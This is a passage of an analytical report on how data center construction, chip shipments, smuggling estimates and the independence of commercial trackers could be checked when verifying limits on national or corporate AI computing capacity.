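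Other estimates are close to 50 percent but cover different groups of projects. The Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) covers planned AI data centers, while the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, expects delays or cancellations at about half of 250 projects above 100 MW announced since 2021, according to AInauten's *Stymied datacentre projects threaten global AI revolution*. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects in the first three months of 2026. These figures don't confirm one another. Rejecting a proposal that has no equipment on order also doesn't reduce the capacity opening that year.

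Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 more proposed sites above 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Trackers agree more closely on projects near completion. SemiAnalysis expects about 3 GW of American computing capacity to use on-site power by the end of 2026, and Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW of on-site generation. However, SemiAnalysis counts IT power, and 3 GW of that would need nearly 4 GW of generation at a peak PUE of 1.3, so the two estimates are further apart than they look.

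### Khazna's steelwork in Ajman

Analysts can also use dated images to check what a company says about its own progress. On October 15, 2024, the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists checked this against a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before. The image showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate.

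On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been. The federation concluded that the steelwork could not have been finished on April 3, but work could have continued in the 18 days before Khazna's statement. Later images are stronger evidence against the claim. In late May and June, builders were still laying what looked like concrete slabs, and in late August the visible metal framework was only nearing completion, with bare foundations at the eastern end.

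The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". For instance, the company might have finished making the steel parts but not put them up, and images of the site could not disprove that. A commitment that required construction reports should therefore define each stage by something visible, such as steel columns standing across the whole foundation, and ask for the date the developer reached it.

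Khazna had also promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025. In an April 2025 update, it moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, a delay of more than a year. It apparently exaggerated its progress on the steel at about the same time. The new date fits both the images and the 18 to 30 months that most data centers take to build.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Photographs of xAI's first Memphis data center provided evidence about whether it kept to the legal limit on gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials offered xAI permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025, photographs taken from a hired plane showed 35. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. In July 2025 regulators approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

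The federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation. xAI and the county health department had said portable turbines could run for up to a year without a permit, which environmental lawyers disputed. The photographs showed how many turbines were on the site, but not how many were running or whether xAI needed permits for all of them. If a permit limited the number in use, an inspector would also need thermal images or fuel records.

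The October image is good evidence that xAI was keeping to the new limit on the number of turbines. Air permits usually limit emissions too, which an ordinary photograph can't measure. The turbine limit also applied to only one site. By mid-2026 xAI had added dozens of temporary turbines at Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, to power its second data center. Thomas puts the operating capacity of the turbines at both sites at about 1.5 GW. A rule meant to limit the company's total pollution or computing would have to count both sites.

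The case still shows that a simple count can work well. The limit was a whole number of turbines, the turbines stood outdoors, and there were more than twice as many as had been offered permits. An analyst could have missed several and still found more than the limit. Regulators also had an application to decide on, and residents had a specific fact to complain about.

### Oracle's air permits in New Mexico

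Permit applications can reveal how a developer plans to stay within a limit before there is anything to photograph. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a campus for OpenAI, called Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In November 2025 the state received applications from a company named Acoma for two gas power plants on the campus, East and West. A plant that can emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. Acoma asked for nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 tons a year for East and 249.97 for West.

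West would therefore have been 0.03 tons, or 60 pounds, below the threshold. Together, the two plants would have emitted up to 498.87 tons, almost twice the threshold, so treating them as one source would have brought the stricter review. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the state's reviewers thought East could emit as much as 521 tons and West 388. To stay within the requested limits, East would have had to emit less than half of what the reviewers thought possible.

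An AI company facing a 500 MW limit on each campus could stay under it by declaring two neighboring campuses of 499 MW each. Satellite images would show the buildings, but the permit applications might be the first evidence that they share an owner or fuel supply. A commitment would need a rule for when neighboring sites count as one, and the verifier would need to read the applications together.

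The filings also showed that the supply of turbines was uncertain. The West plant's application listed 34 turbines of two types, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July. On April 27 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This removed most of the pollution problem, but the fuel cells would still need gas.

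The gas was to come through a new pipeline, which the contract required by August 15, 2026. In March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April staff at the federal energy regulator, FERC, objected that the project lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. The developers failed to get that approval by the May 13 deadline, and two days later FERC began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for the first power to 2029.

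Oracle told investors on June 10 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Thomas noted that no buildings were going up as of April 2026. He thought the first might open by mid-2027 but expected the full project to continue into 2028. SemiAnalysis based its later date on the pipeline filings, which make 2027 look unlikely unless Oracle finds another source of power. A verifier would have good reason to question Oracle's schedule but couldn't offer a firm alternative, because the two trackers' dates for the first buildings are more than a year apart.

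## Following chips from factory to data center

Permits and satellite images can show that a building is ready for computers, but they rarely reveal which chips go into it. Analysts can also track advanced AI chips from the few factories that make them.

Some analysts estimate a country's chip supply from factory output and company accounts, which gives a total but not where the chips are. Others trace particular shipments through customs and corporate records, which can connect a seller to a buyer if the records are accurate. TechInsights takes finished products apart. A teardown can prove who made a component even when the records are false, but not how many more exist.

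### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

An AI chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, packaged with fast memory. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced dies, from supplying Huawei without a license. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart at least one Ascend 910B, among Huawei's best AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported the finding, citing people who knew of the unpublished analysis.

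TechInsights told TSMC its findings before publishing them, and TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department, according to The Japan Times. At about the same time, TSMC stopped shipping to a customer whose chips had ended up with Huawei, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Huawei replied that it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules and had "never launched the 910B chip". But a research firm cited by Bloomberg said Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 910B chips in 2023.

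The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reported that a die TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. In a letter to the Commerce Department (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company that had ordered the dies as if they were for its own products. The teardown could identify the die's manufacturer and design, but linking the design to Sophgo required information about TSMC's customers.

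A teardown of one processor also can't show how many others have the same die. If TSMC had made the dies for only half of all 910Bs, a randomly chosen processor would have an even chance of containing a TSMC die. If engineers took apart ten random processors and found TSMC dies in all of them, they could be 95 percent confident that TSMC's share was above about 74 percent. To estimate quantities, a verifier would need to buy several units from different suppliers and production dates.

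The US inquiry had no public outcome almost two years after the teardown. In April 2025, Reuters' sources expected a penalty of at least $1 billion, since the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. In a letter that December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable". But in August 2026 Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential". In its annual report for 2025, TSMC acknowledged answering the authorities' requests for information and listed no penalty.

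The department does impose such fines. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay the legal maximum of $252 million over exports worth about $126 million to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

### Two million dies or three million

Published estimates of how many dies reached Huawei range from about two million to nearly three million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* reports that TSMC made enough silicon for around a million processors with two dies each, which implies the lower figure. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design. Moolenaar's letter, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the order at roughly $500 million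 of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies.

A rough calculation shows that either number is possible. Each die in Huawei's later processor, the 910C, has an area of about 665 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, so about 80 would fit on a standard wafer. If TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, Sophgo would have received 50,000 wafers, or about 4 million dies, for $500 million. Huawei would then have received 2 million working dies if half of them worked, or 3 million if three-quarters did. At $15,000 per wafer, the same money would have bought only about 2.7 million dies, including any that failed. TSMC knows the price and the number of wafers, so its records could resolve most of the uncertainty.

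### How fast a teardown can work

The companies acted within weeks of the teardown, but according to Moolenaar, Sophgo had been ordering dies in 2023 and 2024. The Chinese AI company iFlytek unveiled a server containing the 910B in August 2023. If TechInsights had obtained a 910B then, it might have exposed the scheme about 14 months earlier, while TSMC was still making the dies.

An even earlier teardown might have found nothing illegal. Bloomberg reported that researchers noticed the 910B in servers as early as 2022, before the Sophgo orders. Huawei had also stockpiled TSMC chips before the ban, so the same kind of die could have come from a legal purchase. To tell whether a die was bought legally, an investigator would need to know when TSMC made it.

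Huawei kept using the dies long after the discovery. In October 2025, TechInsights found that TSMC had also made the dies in the 910C, according to the House committee's December letter. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts to last into 2026. If a treaty had capped China's computing capacity, the 2024 teardown could have helped stop further deliveries, but Huawei would still have had the dies already delivered. A treaty body could find such dies sooner by paying for a teardown of every new AI processor as soon as it goes on sale.

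The case also led to a new source of data, the quarterly reports that chip manufacturers file under a January 2025 rule. The rule requires them to presume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they have vetted the designer. Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the reports in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She warned that the government's decision to stop enforcing a related rule had left a gap in the licensing requirement.

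Further rules took effect on November 19, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC may no longer decide for itself that certain Chinese designs fall outside the controls. It has stopped affected orders unless the customer gets a license, and now examines customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes. Sayari and Strider sell similar checks. Such checks might have led TSMC to question Sophgo, but a real chip designer with a hidden customer would be harder to catch than a shell company.

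### Tracing shipments to Megaspeed

Customs records can show a shipment's sender, recipient, declared value, and product category. The categories are broad, so a server with restricted chips may look much like an ordinary one. Investigators can narrow the search by comparing the shipment with what the buyer could plausibly use.

Suppose records show that a company in Southeast Asia bought 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data center with 5 MW of IT power. The site could run only about 2,400 of them if each chip required about 2,060 watts, as at OpenAI's Abilene campus. The other 7,600 might be in a warehouse, at a second site or in China. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but an inspector would know how many chips to ask about.

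The US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips, shows how much of this work requires legal powers. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce had noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

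The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not disclose whether agents had found chips missing. A commercial tracker could have compared public trade records with the size of the company's data centers, but it could not have demanded Nvidia's sales records or entered the building. Even with those powers, the investigators needed many months to reach the site, and a dishonest buyer could move chips in an afternoon.

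### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smugglers avoid creating records, so estimates of how many chips they move rely on reported cases and assumptions about how many cases go unnoticed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses an estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The median is 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range of about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk counts each chip as one H100-equivalent because most were probably H100s or the similar H200.

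ChinaTalk's own estimate for 2025 was 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 176,000 to 565,000. It came from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a value from a plausible range for each unknown, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times. Demand for smuggled chips probably rose in 2025 because the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. Smugglers could also get the newer B200, which is about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

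The range for 2025 is much narrower than the one for 2024, but analysts had no direct count in either year. Reported cases can establish a minimum for smuggling, which raises the bottom of the range. They provide much less evidence about the maximum, so the upper limit of 565,000 depends heavily on the estimate's assumptions.

ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000, after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of a recent Nvidia chip, that would be 65,000 chips. If all were B200s, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, or half of the revised estimate. The true number is probably lower because the price of a server includes other equipment. Still, a single undiscovered plot of this size could make the estimate badly wrong.

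ChinaTalk's figures for the two years add up to 452,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because the range is wide and both probably draw on some of the same news reports and prosecutions.

### Nvidia's position

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

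His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more carefully worded. In it, Huang says he believes Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This leaves open the possibility that customers diverted chips without Nvidia's knowledge. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was passing chips on to China, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also argued that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

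Huang's admission makes it harder to dismiss smuggling as a rumor, but he did not estimate its size. Nvidia could help estimate it, because the company knows which chips it sold and to whom. It has also deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. If the system can report where chips are running, it could narrow the estimates considerably, although smugglers would have good reason to block those reports. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

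### Estimates of Huawei's output

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI starts its 2026 estimate from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that most AI processors need, because Huawei has trouble getting enough of it.

| Huawei processor | Likely source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
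|---|---|---:|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

To estimate the supply of Chinese HBM, Epoch AI started with SemiAnalysis's figures for how many wafers the memory maker CXMT uses to make it. Epoch assumed that Huawei receives 75 percent of CXMT's output, added output from a smaller supplier, and allowed five months to turn a wafer into a finished processor. If Huawei received only half of CXMT's output, it could make far fewer 950DT processors. The total number of processors would change much less, because the 950DT accounts for only about a fifth of them.

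The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million processors in 2026, but this is weak confirmation of Epoch AI's total because both figures depend partly on Huawei's plans. Half of that total comes from a news report that Huawei planned to make 750,000 950PRs.

ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million chips (600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs) that China has acquired in the roughly two years since early 2024. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is a forecast for a single year, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. ChinaTalk also uses Epoch AI's data for Huawei, so it can't serve as an independent check on Epoch AI's figure. A third tracker that counted only processors with Chinese HBM would report 240,000 for 2026 without contradicting either.

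The number of TSMC dies offers a partial check. A 910B has one main die and a 910C has two, so ChinaTalk's count requires 1.9 million dies, close to the lower estimate of what TSMC made for Sophgo. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need another 860,000, for a total of nearly 2.8 million. That fits Heim's higher estimate but doesn't confirm it, because SMIC also makes dies for Huawei.

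Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of what it expects Nvidia to produce. This comparison uses peak speed and may overstate Huawei's share, because Huawei's software is less mature. Huawei does better against Nvidia in Epoch AI's later projections of total memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work. A treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would treat two processors with the same peak speed as equal, even if one was much better at answering users' questions.

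### A chip balance for China

A verifier can combine these estimates in a simple account of a country's chips:

**installed chips = made + imported − exported − retired**

The verifier would compare the result with the number of chips the country had declared. If the result was much higher, some chips might be at hidden sites.

ChinaTalk provides most of the figures for China. Its estimate of legal imports is the most reliable because the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The almost 1.5 million H20s that China bought make up about three-quarters of its legally imported AI chips but only about half of those chips' computing capacity. ChinaTalk left out orders for more powerful Nvidia chips that were still awaiting a decision. Of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in its estimate of domestic production, about 200,000 come from nine smaller companies and the rest from Huawei.

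| Part of the balance | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Exported or retired | not estimated | not estimated |
| **Installed in China** | **1,816,000** | **about 1.15–3.0 million** |

The limits of the final range are the sums of the lower limits and of the upper limits of the three estimates above it. ChinaTalk's own total is higher, about 2.8 million, because it includes 1,026,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent or operate abroad. These should be counted if a commitment limits Chinese companies, but not if it limits chips on Chinese territory. The estimate of their number is also very uncertain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. None of the four largest American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk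 how much of their computing served Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk suggests that delays over long distances make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader objected that the distance between China and a foreign data center shouldn't prevent training. That seems right, because the chips need fast connections to each other but not to the engineers sending them instructions. A limit on training should therefore cover rented chips.

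Two other figures roughly support the balance. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad. The same reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the balance, if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk is confident in its own total only to within a factor of ten.

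The balance also goes out of date quickly. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, that alone would add the equivalent of almost half the installed total.

The uncertainty is large compared with the violations a verifier would want to detect. Suppose a treaty required China to declare all its AI chips, and the true total was 1,816,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier relying on the range in the table could not confidently reject any declaration above 1.15 million. China could therefore leave out almost 670,000, more than eight times the estimated capacity of the three working buildings at Horinger.

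That calculation is too pessimistic if the errors in the three estimates are independent, because all three are unlikely to be far too high at once. Statisticians combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. The lower limits are 65,000, 258,500 and 344,000 below the estimates, so the combined margin is

√(65,000² + 258,500² + 344,000²) ≈ 435,000.

China could still hide about 435,000 H100-equivalents. At 50 percent utilization, these chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in less than four weeks.

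Knowing exactly how many chips smugglers had brought in would reduce the verifier's margin only to about 350,000. Exact figures for Chinese production alone would reduce it to about 267,000. With both, only the uncertainty about legal imports would remain, and the margin would be 65,000, small enough for the verifier to detect a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching that margin would require production records from Huawei and its suppliers as well as a reliable count of smuggled chips.

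China could also explain a gap by claiming that the missing chips had burned out. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract failed chips, and if a tenth had failed, the installed total would fall by about 180,000. A treaty could close this loophole by requiring owners to keep failed chips until inspectors had checked their serial numbers.

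## Who pays the trackers and who can cut off their data

Several estimates of China's chips depend on the same few firms. Before relying on these estimates, a government would need to know who pays the firms and who could cut off the images and records they use.

### How to vet a tracker

A government could take five steps with any tracker, preferably before it needs an answer about a particular site:

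1. List the customers, and find out how much of the tracker's revenue comes from companies that the commitment binds.
2. List the owners, funders and investments, along with any contract that limits what the tracker may disclose.
3. Ask what the tracker withholds from the public, for how long, and which clients see it first.
4. Get old vintages and calculate the errors for the kind of site the commitment covers. Ask for a record of every change that analysts made by hand.
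5. Trace the images and documents to their suppliers, and work out who could order or persuade each supplier to stop.

A tracker with a conflict of interest can still be useful, but the conflict changes how strongly its reports and its silence count as evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company has exceeded a limit, and two trackers monitor it. One has no ties to the company. The other earns much of its revenue from the company, so it misses or suppresses more violations but also checks very carefully before accusing its customer.

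| Tracker | Reports a real violation | Wrongly reports a violation | Chance of a violation after a report | Chance of a violation after silence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No ties to the company | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Paid by the company | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |

With these invented figures, an accusation from the paid tracker is stronger evidence than one from the other tracker, but its silence is much weaker evidence. Its accusations are stronger only if its caution prevents a larger share of false accusations than of true ones. If caution halved both, an accusation from either tracker would be equally convincing.

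### App Annie's altered estimates

Investors lose money on bad forecasts and can cancel their subscriptions, which should put pressure on trackers to be accurate. The history of App Annie, a firm that estimated the downloads and revenue of mobile apps, shows that this pressure is real but that a firm may respond to it by cheating.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission order *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021) describes how app makers gave App Annie access to their confidential app-store figures in return for a free analysis tool. The firm promised to use the figures only in aggregated and anonymous form, to build a statistical model. It sold the model's estimates to other companies and to more than 100 trading firms.

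From mid-2015, a growing number of App Annie's subscribers complained about the accuracy of its estimates and moved to competitors. In 2016 the chief data scientist proposed overhauling the model, but Bertrand Schmitt, the chief executive, thought this would cost too much and take too long. The company already had a cheaper method. Since at least 2014, engineers in Beijing had looked up apps' real figures and changed the estimates by hand to bring them closer. They kept no record of their changes and concentrated on the apps that mattered most to the highest-paying subscribers.

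App Annie agreed to pay a $10 million penalty, and Schmitt agreed to pay $300,000 and accept a three-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC (2021) said this was the first time it had charged a seller of "alternative data" with securities fraud. Alternative data is information for investors from outside the usual financial sources, such as satellite counts of data centers.

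App Annie advertised that 80 to 90 percent of its estimates for top-ranked apps were within 20 percent of the true figures. But it measured accuracy against the same confidential figures that its engineers used to correct the estimates, so the result was weak evidence of its accuracy for apps whose makers had shared nothing. To test a data center tracker fairly, a verifier would need sites whose true capacity the tracker had never seen.

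The same problem could arise with data centers even if nobody broke a promise. A hyperscaler that subscribes to a tracker might notice a wrong figure for one of its own sites and supply a corrected one. Investors would welcome the better estimate, but a verifier would be getting the company's own declaration under the tracker's name. If the hyperscaler had understated the site's capacity, the tracker would repeat the false figure, and an official might mistake it for independent confirmation.

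There is no public evidence that a data center tracker has secretly changed a figure based on an insider's input. Epoch AI accepted a correction from an industry expert about Meta's site in Ohio, but it recorded the change and the reason for it. If a tracker labels the figures that came from insiders, a verifier can discount them.

Because the engineers focus on high-paying subscribers, a tracker's average error can also be misleading. Suppose a tracker has a typical error of 10 percent at 90 sites that clients follow closely and 50 percent at 10 sites that nobody asks about. It could truthfully advertise an average error of 14 percent, but an undeclared site would probably be among the 10 with the larger error.

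A government might not have the same legal protection as App Annie's subscribers, because the SEC relied on a law against fraud connected with buying and selling securities, and an official checking an AI commitment isn't trading shares. The law firm Patterson Belknap noted in *SEC Reaches Settlement with App Annie* that the commissioners seemed divided over how far the agency's authority should extend. The government would need a contract that prohibited undisclosed changes and let auditors inspect the tracker's records.

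### SemiAnalysis and its subscribers

SemiAnalysis counts hyperscalers among its customers, so it would have a conflict of interest in checking whether they comply with any limit. Knuhtsen and colleagues claim that "all the world's largest tech companies" trust its data center model for billion-dollar decisions.

This conflict is less serious than it looks, because a hyperscaler buys the model to learn about its competitors and so wants accurate figures for every site except perhaps its own. It also knows the true capacity of its own sites, so it would notice if the estimates were consistently poor. The more likely problem is that the firm would hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about a large customer. But SemiAnalysis has publicly contradicted Oracle about its New Mexico campus, so it is willing to challenge at least one large cloud company.

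SemiAnalysis also buys from a company it tracks. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention spending more than $170,000 in one week on Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, whose computing capacity SemiAnalysis estimates for clients. A verifier should list its suppliers as well as its customers, because it could find it hard to work without those suppliers. The spending doesn't suggest that Anthropic influences the estimates.

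The timing of publication is a bigger concern. Investors pay for warnings about delays because other investors don't have them yet. SemiAnalysis told its clients in March 2026 that the New Mexico campus would be late, and in May it sent them a note about the gas pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues published their article on June 18, also for paying readers. They add that the firm has flagged many other delays that "the market is still misunderstanding", and refer readers to the model for details.

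A government could subscribe and get the warnings at the same time as the investors. But the accused company, other governments and the public would still have to buy the evidence to check it, and the product page lists a sales address but no price. A subscription to one tracker also wouldn't include findings that another firm had sold to a single client.

Some firms can profit from a finding before anyone else sees it. Hunterbrook Media, a news publisher with an affiliated investment fund, tells readers whether the fund has a financial interest in each story. Its article *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* disclosed that the fund had no related positions at the time but might take some later. A verifier could require the same disclosure from a tracker, including its analysts' personal investments.

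A verifier should count a prediction as correct only after comparing it with what happened. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. They wrote this more than six months before that date, when the prediction matched CoreWeave's own forecast but had not yet come true.

### Epoch AI's funders and clients

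Epoch AI publishes its data center estimates for free, so it depends less on selling early access. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a March 2026 grant of $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, for the public data center tracker. Coefficient Giving also gave $22.7 million in October for general support. It accounts for almost $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which the page gives amounts.

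Grants from Coefficient Giving protect Epoch AI from pressure by individual hyperscalers but leave it heavily dependent on one donor. A verifier would need to ask what assets Coefficient Giving and its donors hold, and who would pay for new images if the grants stopped.

Epoch AI also does paid work for companies whose data centers it tracks. Its list of paid work includes projects for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, mostly involving tests of AI models. The list also includes research for two investment firms. It gives dates but not payments, and may omit work worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI also holds AI and semiconductor stocks in what it describes as a diversified portfolio. It doesn't name the stocks, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular finding might affect their value.

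Epoch AI's most serious disclosure lapse involved FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

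OpenAI then advertised that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.0 percent for the previous best model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work, but OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing.

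Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. The contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never learned this. Epoch AI promised to disclose future sponsorship and data-access agreements from the outset, and its client list is now more detailed than the descriptions most commercial trackers publish. The episode doesn't show that Epoch AI changed any results for OpenAI. However, a contract can prevent a tracker from naming a client, so a verifier should ask to see contracts as well as client lists.

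Epoch AI may also know more about some data centers than it publishes. In *Work with our experts*, Epoch AI offers to monitor data centers for paying clients, including sites not yet in its database. It also sells fast advice on retainer and lists the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on AI models, as a current or former client. Epoch AI prefers work it can publish and says it seeks full editorial independence, but it makes exceptions, for example when advising governments on sensitive subjects. A verifier would need to know whether such an exception had kept a site out of the public database.

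| Step | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Hyperscalers, chip companies, investors | AI companies, investors, government bodies |
| Owners, funders and investments | A verifier would have to ask | Mostly Coefficient Giving; owns AI and chip stocks |
| What the public doesn't see | Most site data and current warnings | Some private monitoring and advice |
| Vintages and errors | Quarterly workbooks for subscribers; publishes changes in its totals | Free downloads, a public changelog and self-reported errors |
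| Main sources | Property records, permits, public-records requests, satellite images | Satellite images, permits, company statements, chip sales |

Epoch AI is more open, but SemiAnalysis tracks far more sites. A government could use Epoch AI's public calculations to check a sample of SemiAnalysis's figures, as long as the two firms hadn't both relied on the same statement by the data center's owner.

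### Planet's Middle East images

A tracker with honest owners and careful analysts still can't monitor a site if its supplier stops selling images. Planet Labs showed in 2026 how quickly this can happen. The American company's fleet of more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. On March 6, Planet began delaying new satellite images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On March 11, it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but that the decision was its own. It wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces and civilians.

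On April 4, Planet told customers it would withhold the images indefinitely, as Shakil reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). This time it cited a request from the US government, which it said had gone to all satellite image providers. The restriction applied to images dating back to March 9. Planet would release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

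Vantor, another large American supplier, said the government had not contacted it. It had already limited who could order new images of parts of the Middle East or buy old ones, under a policy it said it had followed for years. A customer could lose access to both companies' images whether or not the government had asked for limits.

The evidence on whether access has returned is mixed. On July 5, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored access to its Middle East images. American attacks on Iran resumed two days later. In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) cited the New York Times in describing restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on December 2 that companies were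 still limiting access. Planet may have lifted only part of its restriction in July, or imposed a new one afterwards. Some images are still released, such as the Planet photograph in Abdel-Ghani's article of a Saudi airport on September 18.

A delay of four days or two weeks would hardly matter to someone monitoring data centers, because construction takes so long. A gap of almost four months, from March 9 to early July, could hide major changes. One building at Huawei's Horinger campus still had a crane over it in March 2026 and appeared to be running by May, so an analyst with a similar gap there would have missed the whole change. The Gulf restrictions may also affect Khazna's data center in Ajman, whose first phase is due in December 2026. An analyst who wanted to check the opening might need to find another supplier.

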